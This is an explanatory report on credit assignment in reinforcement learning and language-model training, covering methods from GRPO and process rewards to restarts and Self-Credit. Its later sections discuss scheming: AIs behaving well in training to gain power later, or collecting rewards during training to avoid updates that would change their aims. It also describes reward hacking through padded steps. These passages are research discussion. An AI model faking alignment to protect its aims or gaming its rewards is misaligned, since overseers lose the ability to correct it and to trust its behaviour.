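Mesnard and colleagues use another method, called *counterfactual credit assignment*. They still subtract an expected return from the actual return, but they calculate the expected return after the episode, using what the agent has since learned about its luck. Once Alice knows how good Megan is, she can see that a win was likely, so winning is only weak evidence of how well she played.

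In the shop's unlucky episode, the ordinary estimate of the good advice's advantage was −1.8, because unrelated profits of −2.3 lowered the total to −1.3. If the shop keeps a log of the unrelated profits, the assistant can lower its expectation to 0.5 − 2.3 = −1.8. The estimate is then −1.3 − (−1.8) = +0.5, which is the advice's true advantage.

However, the expectation must not be based on anything that reveals the action. If it were also based on the supplier's name, it would be 1 − 2.3 = −1.3, and the advice would get zero credit. The agent would conclude that nothing it did made any difference, which Mesnard and colleagues compare to learned helplessness. They prove that if the added information is independent of the action, given the state in which the agent took it, the estimate is unbiased and its variance is no higher than with the ordinary expectation.

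The algorithm learns which information to use. One network processes the whole episode and produces a summary that helps predict the return. Another network predicts the agent's action from that summary. Training penalises the summary if it allows a better prediction of the action than the policy's own probabilities do. The agent's later actions count as luck here because they were not part of the decision being evaluated.

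The first test of this method used a task with no delay. The agent has to match a number, and it receives a noisy reward along with data from which it can work out the noise. More noise badly hurt the ordinary policy gradient method but had almost no effect on this one. With very little noise, this method did worse than the ordinary one because its summary still contained some information about the action, so the agent attributed some of its own results to chance.

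They then made the Key-to-Door game harder. Every apple in an episode was worth either 1 or 10, chosen at random, while opening the door earned only 1. Their method learned to fetch the key quickly and consistently. A standard method needed around 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, and both versions of hindsight credit assignment also did worse than theirs. When every apple was worth 1, their method and the standard one both solved the game perfectly, but the hindsight methods struggled even to collect apples. This is good evidence that the new method removes noise without hurting performance much, at least where the agent can observe the source of the noise. In the shop without a log, the only evidence about luck would be the total profit, which also depends on the advice.

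### Linking distant moments

Agents with a memory can carry credit across a long delay more directly. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* introduces Temporal Value Transport, in which an agent stores a description of every moment in an episode and learns to look up the ones that help it predict its rewards. If the agent stands at the door and recalls whether it picked up the key, the algorithm treats the recall as a sign that the two moments are connected.

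Whenever a recall at step t′ is strong enough, the algorithm adds an artificial reward to each earlier step t:

r(t) ← r(t) + α · w(t) · V(t′ + 1)

Here w(t) is the share of the agent's attention that went to the memory from step t, V(t′ + 1) is the return the agent expects just after the recall, and α is a discount, set to 0.9 in one experiment. The last 1/(1−γ) steps before the recall get no added value, because ordinary learning already covers them. The calculation leaves out the apples collected between the key and the door.

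The paper tests this on a task in which the agent must find a coloured square in a maze, spend 30 seconds collecting apples, and then pick the square of the same colour from a set of four. When the apples were valuable, only the agent with value transport learned to look for the first square. The others did slightly better than chance because they sometimes saw it by accident. In the Key-to-Door task, value transport cut the variance of the return used to train the early actions by a factor of nearly 100. Value transport also worked across two gaps, in a game where the agent needed a key to see the square.

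The agent still has to succeed by accident a few times before it has anything useful to recall. Recalling a moment also shows only that the memory helped with a prediction. A vending model might look up an old weather forecast to predict its profit, and the algorithm would then reward whatever the model was doing when it first read the forecast. Harutyunyan and colleagues call the method biased and suggest combining its way of picking out past moments with their own unbiased estimates. On ordinary tasks that didn't need long-term credit, the agent mostly performed as well with transport as without it, and slightly worse on one.

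Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, object that value transport passes back the whole expected return, even when the earlier event explains only part of it. Their method learns how much each earlier state contributes, by fitting this prediction of every reward:

r(t) ≈ g(t) · [c(0) + c(1) + … + c(t−1)] + b(t)

The term b(t) is the reward predicted from the current state alone, c(k) is the contribution of the state at step k, and g(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether past events matter now. After learning c, the agent receives c(t) as an extra reward, a *synthetic return*, as soon as it reaches the state at step t, without waiting for the real reward.

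In one test, the agent has to catch 20 falling balls but learns its score only at the end. With synthetic returns, it caught all 20 after 60 million steps, while the same agent without them averaged 13 after 200 million. Synthetic returns also solved Key-to-Door, where the extra reward spiked when the agent picked up the key. In the Atari game Skiing, which penalises missed gates only at the end of a run, the agent reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps. Agent57, the first deep reinforcement learning agent to reach that level, needed 43.5 billion. The comparison uses each agent's best run, and Raposo and colleagues report large differences between their agent's runs.

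Because the formula is a regression, it can't separate the effects of the two emails if the assistant always sends both. Contributions of 1 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 0 and 1, or a half each. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that when several states predict the same reward, the method doesn't determine which one gets the credit. The method also assumes that past events matter at only one later moment, which suits a task like opening a door better than a year of trading.

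### Memory and credit

Memory helped these agents, so *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* tests whether a network with a better memory can solve the problem without a special algorithm. The network it tests is the transformer, the type behind modern language models. The paper defines two separate lengths. A task's *memory length* is how far back an agent has to look to predict rewards and observations or to choose well. Its *credit assignment length* is how many steps of reward an agent has to add up before the best action has a higher total than the others.

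Memory length and credit assignment length can differ completely. An agent that sees a colour at the start and needs it 1,000 steps later requires a long memory, but the action it is rewarded for comes just before the reward. If the agent has to find the colour first, its credit assignment length is also long, because the search is rewarded only at the end. The shop's assistant needs no memory, but its credit assignment length equals the delay.

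An agent can remember an early action, such as sending an email, without learning whether it affected a later outcome. Many standard tests measure memory and credit assignment together, so "When Do Transformers Shine in RL? Decoupling Memory from Credit Assignment" uses mazes that test them separately. Transformers helped agents remember observations from as many as 1,500 steps earlier, but they didn't improve long-term credit assignment. They also needed a lot of data, even on some tasks with short delays.

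These experiments measure what the architecture adds to standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They don't show how well a trained language model could use what it has read about running shops to guess which decision mattered. The definition of credit length also uses expected rewards, so it leaves out the noise that makes the shop hard to learn from.

### What the data can establish

All these methods estimate influence from episodes in which the agent took one action at each point. A more reliable test is to go back and try another. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, sets out when this works. The quantity of interest is:

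Δ = average of [return after action a − return after alternative a′], from the same state

The tester restores everything that could affect what follows, takes action a in one copy and a′ in the other, and lets both continue under the same policy, time limit and scoring rule. Zhang proves that the average difference between the copies' scores is an unbiased estimate of Δ. A different alternative action or a different policy afterwards gives a different Δ, so no single Δ is the definitive credit of the action.

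In a simulation of the shop with T = 100, giving both copies the same random profits makes every difference exactly 1, so a single pair is enough. If each copy draws its profits separately, the average difference is still 1, but the tester needs about 1,570 pairs. Training methods for language models can use restarts of this kind when the developer controls the environment.

Estimating an action's effect from only a log of past episodes requires two further conditions. First, both actions must sometimes occur in the same recorded situation, so that their outcomes can be compared. Second, among episodes that look the same in the log, the choice of action must be unrelated to how well each action would have turned out. Statisticians call these conditions *positivity* and *exchangeability*.

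Zhang gives an example in which the log can't even show whether an action helped or hurt. A variable Z, which the log doesn't record, is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The agent takes action 1 when Z is 1 and action 0 when Z is 0. The visible history is always the same, and the reward is always 1. The table also lists the reward the other action would have earned in two possible worlds.

| Hidden Z | Action taken | Reward received | Other action's reward, world A | Other action's reward, world B |
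|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, action 1 would always earn 1, while action 0 would earn 1 only half the time, so action 1 is better by ½ on average. In world B the rewards are reversed, and action 1 is worse by ½. Both worlds produce the same log. Neither more data nor a better algorithm would make it possible to tell them apart, because they differ only in rewards that nobody received.

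An agent learning from its own experience usually avoids hidden confounding, because its policy picks actions at random with known probabilities. If the log contains everything the policy saw, no unrecorded factor can bias the estimate of an action's effect. The risk is greater with records of human decisions, or with logs that omit part of what the agent knew. For example, a shop manager may have picked a wholesaler after a phone call that no one wrote down.

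*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a gambling example in which the hidden information matters a great deal. A player chooses between two slot machines by intuition, and would have won three times as often by always playing the machine they didn't pick. A record of wins on each machine doesn't show this. The player needs to know how often they would win on machine 0 when they are about to play machine 1. To find out, they could write down which machine they intend to play and then toss a coin to decide whether to switch.

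Randomising in this way is also the best available test for a real shop, because nobody can rerun the shop's year with the other supplier. A company with many similar shops could assign the suppliers by lottery and compare average profits at the end of the year. This would identify the average difference between the suppliers, but not what any one shop would have earned with the other supplier.

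## Dividing credit within a language model's training episode

A developer training a language model can usually run the same task many times. The most common training method has the model attempt each task several times, compares the final rewards, and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to credit individual steps instead. The best of these have beaten uniform credit in recent tests, but others have done no better, and one left the model far worse than before training.

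An episode here is one attempt at one task. According to Zhang, answering an easy mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, and answering a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to more than 30,000. An agent task has 10 to more than 100 turns, where a turn is one message from the model and the environment's response. In one set-up with SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The outcome reward is typically 1 or 0.

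### The same credit for every token

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, scores each attempt against the others in its group. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, give the advantage of attempt i as:

A(i) = (R(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, regardless of the token's contribution. Text from tools or websites receives none because training leaves it out of the update, as *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.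 If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

The drawback is that when a long attempt fails, GRPO penalises a wrong tool call at turn 3 and the dozens of correct moves after it equally. Over many attempts, however, it distinguishes useful actions from irrelevant ones. An action that appears in all eight attempts gets a total of 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. An action that appears in both successes but only two of the failures gets +2.31. This is the same averaging that the shop's assistant used, and it has the same problem of noise.

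This problem gets worse in longer tasks, but it's hard to say by how much. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than with one, but warns that no fixed multiplier holds for every task. One reported symptom is the "echo trap", in which an agent trained on final rewards starts repeating itself, for example by calling the same tool with the same inputs. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find a common pattern across 1,547 papers on long tasks: a single final result becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and researchers respond by creating feedback for individual steps.

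### Critics and process reward models

Before GRPO, developers mostly used PPO, which trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the final reward from each point in the text. Generalized advantage estimation then turns changes in the prediction into credit, as it did for the walking robots. But it is difficult to train a critic that predicts reliably throughout texts of thousands of tokens, and GRPO doesn't need a critic. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reports that critics perform poorly for language models and do worse than GRPO-style methods.

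A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. Math-Shepherd, an early example, creates its training labels automatically. From each step, a model completes the solution several times, and the step counts as correct if enough completions reach the right answer. The process reward model learns to predict these labels, so it can score new steps without any completions. Process reward models work best in mathematics, where it is often possible to check a step on its own. A web search is harder to score because its value depends on what it finds.

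A model can also learn to raise its reward without improving its solutions. Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and the reward is their sum, 1.9. Adding five safe but pointless steps at 0.9 each raises the reward to 6.4 without fixing the mistake in the second step. A method called PURE uses the lowest score instead of the sum, so the padded solution still gets 0.1.

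*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that edit video. GRPO with only a final reward raised the overall score from 0.284 to 0.413. Adding a process reward, which scores individual steps, at a constant weight produced lower scores than plain GRPO on all but one type of task. The paper links the decline to agents that collected process rewards while completing fewer tasks. Gradually reducing the weight of the process reward during training raised the overall score to 0.447.

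Wang and colleagues have the agent write a short assessment of its own progress before each action, and they count each assessment as a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. They phase these rewards in after the agent has had some practice and phase them out before training ends. On WebShop, a simulated online store, a model with 4 billion parameters succeeded 71.9% of the time after plain GRPO. Writing the assessments without rewarding them raised this to 77.3%, and rewarding them added only 0.8 points. The rewards helped the same model more on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, where it succeeded 86.7% of the time with plain GRPO, 91.4% with unrewarded assessments and 96.9% with rewarded ones. However, the method adds the step rewards into a single score for each attempt before GRPO compares the attempts, so every token in an attempt still gets the same credit.

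### Restarting from the middle

VinePPO has the model continue several times from an intermediate point in an attempt and uses the average reward in place of the critic's prediction.

Suppose a coding agent calls a tool that deletes some files. Six of 8 continuations from just before the call succeed, but only 1 of 8 from just after it does. The call's estimated effect is 1/8 − 6/8 = −0.625. If the original attempt succeeded anyway, GRPO would have given the call the same positive credit as the rest of the attempt.

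*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) shows that this change in the success rate equals the action's advantage if the only reward is for final success and each action has a fixed result. If the tool's response is partly random, the change also includes luck, as RUDDER's redistributed rewards do.

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. The standard error in this example is 0.19, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.25 to −1. That is enough to identify a disastrous tool call, but most steps have much smaller effects. Detecting an effect of 0.05 when about half of attempts succeed would take about 1,570 continuations from each point, by the formula from the supplier example.

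Restarts also take a lot of computation. Eight restarts from each of 64 turns would produce 512 continuations. Each covers half the task on average, so together they would equal about 256 full attempts. Some methods therefore restart only where the reasoning moves from one part of the problem to the next. In an agent task, the developer also has to restore the files, web pages and accounts to their state at the restart point. Zhang reports that VinePPO beat ordinary PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, where a restart needs little more than the text so far.

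### Comparing turns across attempts

GiGPO gets some of the benefit of a restart by reusing the attempts already sampled for GRPO. It finds turns that began from the same observation in different attempts at the same task, then compares the rewards that followed. Suppose three attempts at a shopping task reach the same page of search results. Two open the first product and succeed, while the third opens another product and fails. The later rewards are 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.67, so the turns get +0.33, +0.33 and −0.67. GiGPO can divide these values by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, before adding them to the credit for the whole attempt.

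The quality of the comparison depends on how closely the situations match. Two agents may see the same page after different histories, for instance if only one has already ruled out the first product. In a long and varied task, many turns have no match.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two kinds of credit but changes the balance from turn to turn:

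credit = (1 − λ) × whole-attempt credit + λ × turn-level credit

λ = 0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1

Here c is the average negative log probability of the tokens in the model's message, divided by the average for the attempt. A typical message has c = 1, so turn-level credit gets a weight of 0.75. The idea is that an unusual message, which has a high c, often marks a point where the model was choosing between different actions, so the choice is more likely to matter. To check this, the researchers generated 32 new responses at each of 64 decision points. Two responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the points with higher c, compared with 10.4% at the others.

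They trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps per task, and on WebShop, with up to 15. The smaller model succeeded on 96.9% of ALFWorld tasks and 81.0% of WebShop tasks, and the larger on 98.2% and 83.6%. The GRPO results they listed for comparison were 72.8% and 56.8% for the smaller model and 77.6% and 66.1% for the larger, but these came from an earlier paper with its own training set-up.

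The paper's own controls are more informative. It trained the smaller model on ALFWorld under matched conditions and changed only the way it mixed the credit:

- Whole-attempt credit alone reached 85.9%, and turn-level credit alone reached 84.6%.
- The best constant mixture, half of each, reached 93.1%.
- The adaptive mixture reached 96.9%. When the researchers shuffled its c scores among the turns of each attempt, it reached only 88.5%.

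More than half of the 24-point lead over the older GRPO figure disappears when the whole-attempt version gets the same training. Most of the rest comes from combining the two kinds of credit, and adapting the mixture adds 3.8 points. The 96.9% averages three evaluations of a single trained model at the point in training where it scored best, so another training run might give a somewhat different result.

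### Judging turns after the attempt

A *hindsight critic* is a language model that reads the complete record of an attempt and judges each turn. In HCAPO, the critic also writes alternative continuations to estimate what might have happened. CriticSearch, a method for search agents, also gives its critic the correct answer. These methods take less compute than real restarts, but unless the developer checks the critic's judgments against some restarts, they are only one model's untested estimates of what would have happened.

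*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives more weight to tokens that strongly affect the probabilities of the model's final answers. It estimates this effect either by altering the tokens or by using gradients. This takes much less computation than measuring how each token changes the reward, but a token can strongly affect the answer without making it more likely to be right.

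*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent identify its own important turns. When a long search fills the agent's context, the agent writes a summary and cites the turns that supplied the key evidence. Because the agent could cite everything, the method compares citations across the group of attempts. A turn gets extra positive credit if similar turns are cited in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones. It gets an extra penalty if the citations come from at least two failed attempts and no successful ones, and ordinary GRPO credit if they come from both kinds of attempt.

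They tested this on three sets of difficult research questions. The table compares it with whole-attempt credit and turn-level comparison, and includes the matched ALFWorld results. For ALFWorld, the third column gives the best constant mixture of the two kinds of credit, the closest equivalent of GiGPO. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test and model size | Whole-attempt credit | Turn-level comparison | Newest method |
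|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 85.9 | 93.1 | 96.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 8 billion | 27.7 | 26.1 | 40.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 32 billion | 33.3 | 38.2 | 47.0 |
| GAIA, small Gemma model | 34.3 | 13.3 | 39.2 |
| xBench-DeepSearch, small Gemma model | 11.3 | 12.0 | 16.7 |

Plain GRPO roughly matched or far outperformed turn-level comparison in three of the five tests. On GAIA it also beat the other two methods in the study, both of which shorten the agent's context. The newest method scored highest in every test, beating GRPO by 5 to 14 points, but all of these comparisons come from the researchers who designed it.

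Part of the advantage on BrowseComp-Plus may come from the summaries. SUPO, a method that summarises but gives every token equal credit, scored 32.1% with the smaller model and 36.9% with the larger one, 8.5 and 10.1 points below Self-Credit. The test has only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions.

These results suggest that a poor rule for dividing credit can be worse than not dividing it. Without the comparison between attempts, the smaller model scored 28.9%, below SUPO. Without the extra penalty for turns cited only in failed attempts, it scored 26.5%, because it learned to keep searching instead of committing to an answer. Citing turns at random gave 32.5%, about the same as SUPO.

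### Textual feedback in Composer 2.5

The coding-software company Cursor used a more direct method for its model Composer 2.5. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, training attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single mistake among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward. Cursor gives the example of a model that tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and carries on successfully.

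To correct the mistake, the developers go back to that turn and insert a short hint, such as a reminder of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the unavailable tool and more likely to choose a valid one. For that turn only, training then moves the probabilities the model gives without the hint towards those it gave with the hint. The model is also still trained on the ordinary reward for the whole attempt. Cursor used the method for several kinds of behaviour, including coding style and how the model communicates.

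The hint describes what the model should do differently, which a reward of 0 can't. But a person or another program must first identify what was wrong with the turn. This is easy when the problem is a missing tool, but it would be much harder when the problem is a vending model's choice of wholesaler.

Cursor doesn't report how Composer 2.5 would have performed without the hints, so their contribution is unknown. In the video-editing study, a related technique trained a model to match its own behaviour after it had seen suggestions for each turn, which lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.044. Local feedback can therefore make a model much worse, although that study's task and suggestions were different from Cursor's.

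### One bit per attempt

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that learning from final results is bound to be slow in long tasks because each attempt reveals so little. His essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares this kind of learning with pretraining. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits of information, but a model late in pretraining can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits per token. A reward for success or failure carries at most 1 bit per attempt, so an attempt of more than 10,000 tokens gives the model less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For long agent tasks, Ord assumes about a million tokens of output, which lowers the limit to 1 bit per million tokens.

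Even 1 bit is possible only when the model succeeds half the time. The essay *bits per sample* gives the limit for a success rate p:

bits per attempt = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of 0.81 bits of information when the model succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds in 1 of 100. Developers therefore get more information from each attempt if they choose tasks that the model can solve sometimes but not always.

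Ord presents these figures as limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. He notes that much of the information in internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of little use. He guesses that reinforcement learning will keep producing deep skill in the tasks developers train on, with less of the broad improvement that came from pretraining.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts the count of bits but argues that they are unusually valuable because they all concern success at the task. As evidence, it says that reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few hundred updates, and sometimes within ten. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts provides a signal for every token but works less well. This explains why a few bits can greatly improve a model that is already close to succeeding,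 though the essay agrees that they wouldn't be enough to teach a model language from scratch.

Another reply is that one result can adjust many decisions at once. The Hacker News commenter bogtog suggests thinking of an attempt as 100 small decisions that each receive about a hundredth of a bit, but the total is still one bit. As *sft v rl* (2025) explains, the reward may change billions of parameters, but multiplying one number by a long gradient creates no new information about the task.

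Using each success-or-failure result to evaluate many decisions can still greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a task involves 20 independent yes-or-no decisions, and each correct one raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points. Testing one decision takes about 3,140 attempts, half with each option. If the model varies all 20 decisions independently, the same 3,140 attempts can test all of them, whereas separate experiments would take 62,800. Statisticians call an experiment that varies several factors together a factorial design.

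Even with this saving, long tasks require many attempts. With 200 equally important decisions, each could add only half a percentage point, and testing them together would take about 314,000 attempts. Ten times as many decisions would need 100 times as many attempts. Uniform credit works better if a few decisions have most of the effect, because their influence can be detected after fewer attempts.

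Finer feedback can raise the 1-bit limit, which comes from the developer's choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning in general. *sft v rl* shows that if every token gets its own right-or-wrong mark, an attempt of T tokens can provide up to T bits. But the extra feedback has to contain new evidence. A restart provides new evidence because each continuation produces another result, and one of Cursor's hints also provides it. GiGPO only makes better use of results already available to GRPO. A process reward model adds information only to the extent that its scores are right.

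### Episodes measured in hours

The longest reported training episodes probably last a few hours, up to about six. This is an estimate, because Zhang and Cursor give episode lengths in tokens or turns. The longest episodes in Zhang's survey are tasks on a simulated desktop computer, at up to a million tokens. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, a model would take about 5.6 hours to write that many. The writing would actually take less time, because many of the tokens are tool output that the model only reads, but the tools also take time to run. Many episodes are far shorter. In the ALFWorld experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a complete round of training, with 128 attempts and the update that followed, took about six minutes.

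## How far ahead training can shape a model

When a coding agent's training attempt lasts six hours, a bug that surfaces six weeks later has no effect on its reward. Every training process has such a limit, and the argument for it takes only two premises:

1. Training changes a model only by updating it.
2. An update can depend only on what has happened by the time the developer makes it.

No update can respond to a consequence that arrives after training ends. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith relies on this point in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, Carlsmith explains, no update can penalise the model for ignoring what its actions cause more than six months later. The limit is six months only for actions on the first day. It is one month for an action on 1 June, and it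 averages three months if the model acts at a steady rate throughout.

A training update can't depend on consequences that haven't happened yet, but it can depend on a forecast of them. If a manager rewards a model's plan because they expect it to succeed within three years, the model gets the same update whether or not the plan later fails. A model can also learn from records of the distant past, such as histories of nineteenth-century railways that describe decisions and their results decades later. In both cases the model may learn about long-run consequences without learning from the long-run consequences of its own actions.

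The first premise holds only if "updating" includes choosing between trained models as well as adjusting parameters. Developers compare several trained models and keep the best one, which affects what people use. This selection can't respond to the future either, so the conclusion still holds. But it can favour behaviour whose benefits come later in training than ordinary updates would account for.

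### The incentivized episode

Carlsmith uses the term *incentivized episode* for the period after an action during which the action's consequences can directly affect training updates. This period can be much shorter than training itself. If an agent gets its reward after six hours and every new attempt starts afresh, the incentivized episode is at most six hours.

He distinguishes this from the *intuitive episode*, the natural unit that developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The two often coincide, because developers tend to give the reward at the end of that unit and then reset the environment. But what happens outside the unit can still affect training, even if developers call the unit an episode.

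Pretraining encourages a language model to prepare for tokens beyond the next one, even though someone might treat each next-token prediction as a separate episode. The model reuses calculations from earlier in the text when it makes later predictions, so training on an error in a later prediction also changes how the model processes the earlier text.

It is harder to tell what training encourages when actions in one episode change the rewards in the next. Carlsmith imagines an agent that can either take a reward of 1 today or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If developers call each day an episode, whether the agent learns to take the 1 depends on the training algorithm.

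### Cooperating with a later self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested a similar choice. At every step an agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

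Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 at the current step and raises it by 1 at the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The agent can't see its previous action, and the researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so each action should get credit only for the reward at its own step. An agent that learns as intended will therefore defect.

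With an ordinary policy gradient method, the agents did learn to defect. At any moment the policy cooperates with some fixed probability, whatever the agent did before. The agent is therefore equally likely to have cooperated earlier whether it now cooperates or defects, and cooperating earns 0.5 less on average than defecting. Each update tends to make cooperation rarer, although the agent would earn more in the long run by always cooperating.

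Q-learning sometimes led to cooperation, even with γ at 0. In 10 of 30 runs the agent cooperated most of the time, and in longer experiments it still did so after 50,000 steps. The agent began these runs with an invented memory of a bad defection and with its previous action set to cooperation. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

The agent in these runs kept an average reward for each action and usually chose the action with the higher average, so it went through stretches of mostly cooperating and mostly defecting. Most cooperations followed other cooperations and earned 0, while many defections followed other defections and earned −0.5. Averaging rewards across both kinds of stretch can make cooperating look about as good as defecting. This is a form of confounding, because the previous action affects the reward and also tends to match the current one.

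The researchers also tried *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. They ranked agents by their reward at the last step before each replacement. At that step, an agent that consistently cooperates earns 0 and one that consistently defects earns −0.5, so selection favours cooperation. The ordinary updates inside each agent still push towards defection. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate.

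Cooperation survived even when replacement happened after every step, too soon for an agent to benefit from its own sacrifice. Krueger and colleagues explain this with a group of five cooperating agents, all earning 0. If one starts to defect, it earns 0.5, and the algorithm copies it over another agent. At the next step the original defector earns −0.5, the lowest reward in the group, so the algorithm replaces it. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago, so it tends to have a good score.

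To remove the incentive, the researchers moved each agent to a different copy of the game after every step, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a competitor. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, though it still reached 20% with ten agents and replacement at every step. The same remedy failed in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed its users' interests faster and further.

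For language models, these results suggest that GRPO, a policy gradient method, won't by itself teach a model to sacrifice reward in one attempt to gain more in another. Selection by developers is a possible exception. The online essay *Non-myopia stories* says that engineers who tune a training set-up are loosely running population-based training, but that their selection is probably too weak to matter. Picking the best of 32 trained models supplies at most 5 bits of information, whereas 100,000 pass-or-fail attempts can supply up to 100,000 bits. Carlsmith also expects such outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than the gradient updates, depending on the details.

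### Short rewards and distant aims

A model can acquire aims that extend beyond its incentivized episode, even if no update directly encourages them. In Carlsmith's example, a model is rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It might learn to want as many coins as possible within those ten minutes or over all time. If both aims lead to the same behaviour during the ten minutes, both earn the same reward. He compares this with human evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so can't have selected for effects a trillion years away, although some people care about such effects.

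Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several kinds of motive that fit the same training equally well. A model might want the influence that its training gives it, or something closely tied to that influence, such as reward. It might want something it could later achieve with that influence, or it might have a mixture of other motives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues more generally that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the model need not end up pursuing reward at all. If so, when the reward arrives doesn't determine how far ahead the model's aims extend.

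One argument for expecting distant aims is that they are simpler. *Non-myopia stories* describes a hypothetical AI that gets a reward each day for the stamps it has collected. Wanting stamps indefinitely is a simpler aim than wanting them until 11:59 pm today, because it needs no deadline. If training favours simple aims, it may favour that one. But this argument assumes the model is a planner with an explicit goal. A commenter on the essay expects training to produce a collection of habits that earned stamps in the past, which might include no such goal. Another replies that training would favour planners over habits because planners can adapt to a change before they lose reward.

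The main argument against distant aims is that acting on them lowers a model's reward whenever the two conflict. A vending model that cared about the thirteenth month would pay $200 more for the better cooling unit, and training on year-long episodes would discourage that. Distant aims can therefore survive only if they rarely conflict with the reward, or if the model sets them aside during training. *Non-myopia stories* gives an example of the second possibility. An AI that wants only blue stamps loses reward by ignoring other colours. If it also cared about what happens after training, it might collect every colour during training to avoid an update that would change its aims, and caring about the distant future would then increase its reward.

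Longer training episodes don't remove this uncertainty. Carlsmith notes that a month is still very different from a trillion years, so the basic argument against distant aims applies to month-long and five-minute episodes alike. He still suspects that models trained on longer episodes are somewhat more likely to develop such aims, because they get more practice thinking about the future. He calls part of this suspicion a hazy intuition he can't justify.

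### Long-range skill without long-range rewards

A model's ability to make good long-run decisions is separate from whether it has long-run aims. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has listed several ways a model could gain this ability without training that traces late results back to early actions. People or other AI systems can tell the model which of its actions were useful. Developers can supervise its reasoning instead of the results. They can also train it to predict difficult material, since doing that well may require something like the methods people use to plan. Shah also thinks that powerful AI may not need long-term reasoning, depending on how the terms are defined.

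People rely on the second and third of these. A shopkeeper who signs a ten-year lease has usually never completed one, but has read contracts, heard about other people's leases and learned from shorter commitments. Checking for penalty clauses is useful whether a contract lasts three months or ten years. A language model has read about far more long-run decisions than any shopkeeper, including many that went wrong.

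The case against is that practice on shorter tasks never tests the model's judgement of causes that matter only after a long delay, such as equipment wear or competitors' responses to a price cut. Reinforcement learning can also weaken good judgement that the model got from text. The vending model may have learned that cheap cooling units fail early, but in a year-long episode it earns more by buying them anyway. Short-run training is therefore most likely to help with long-run choices when the same action is good on both time scales, and it can do harm when the two conflict.

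### How models trade money against time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models value later rewards. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model valued as highly as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, the delay halves the money's value to the model.

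GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve and fitted an exponential one poorly. Among the models tested, larger ones fitted the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse. These results leave out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

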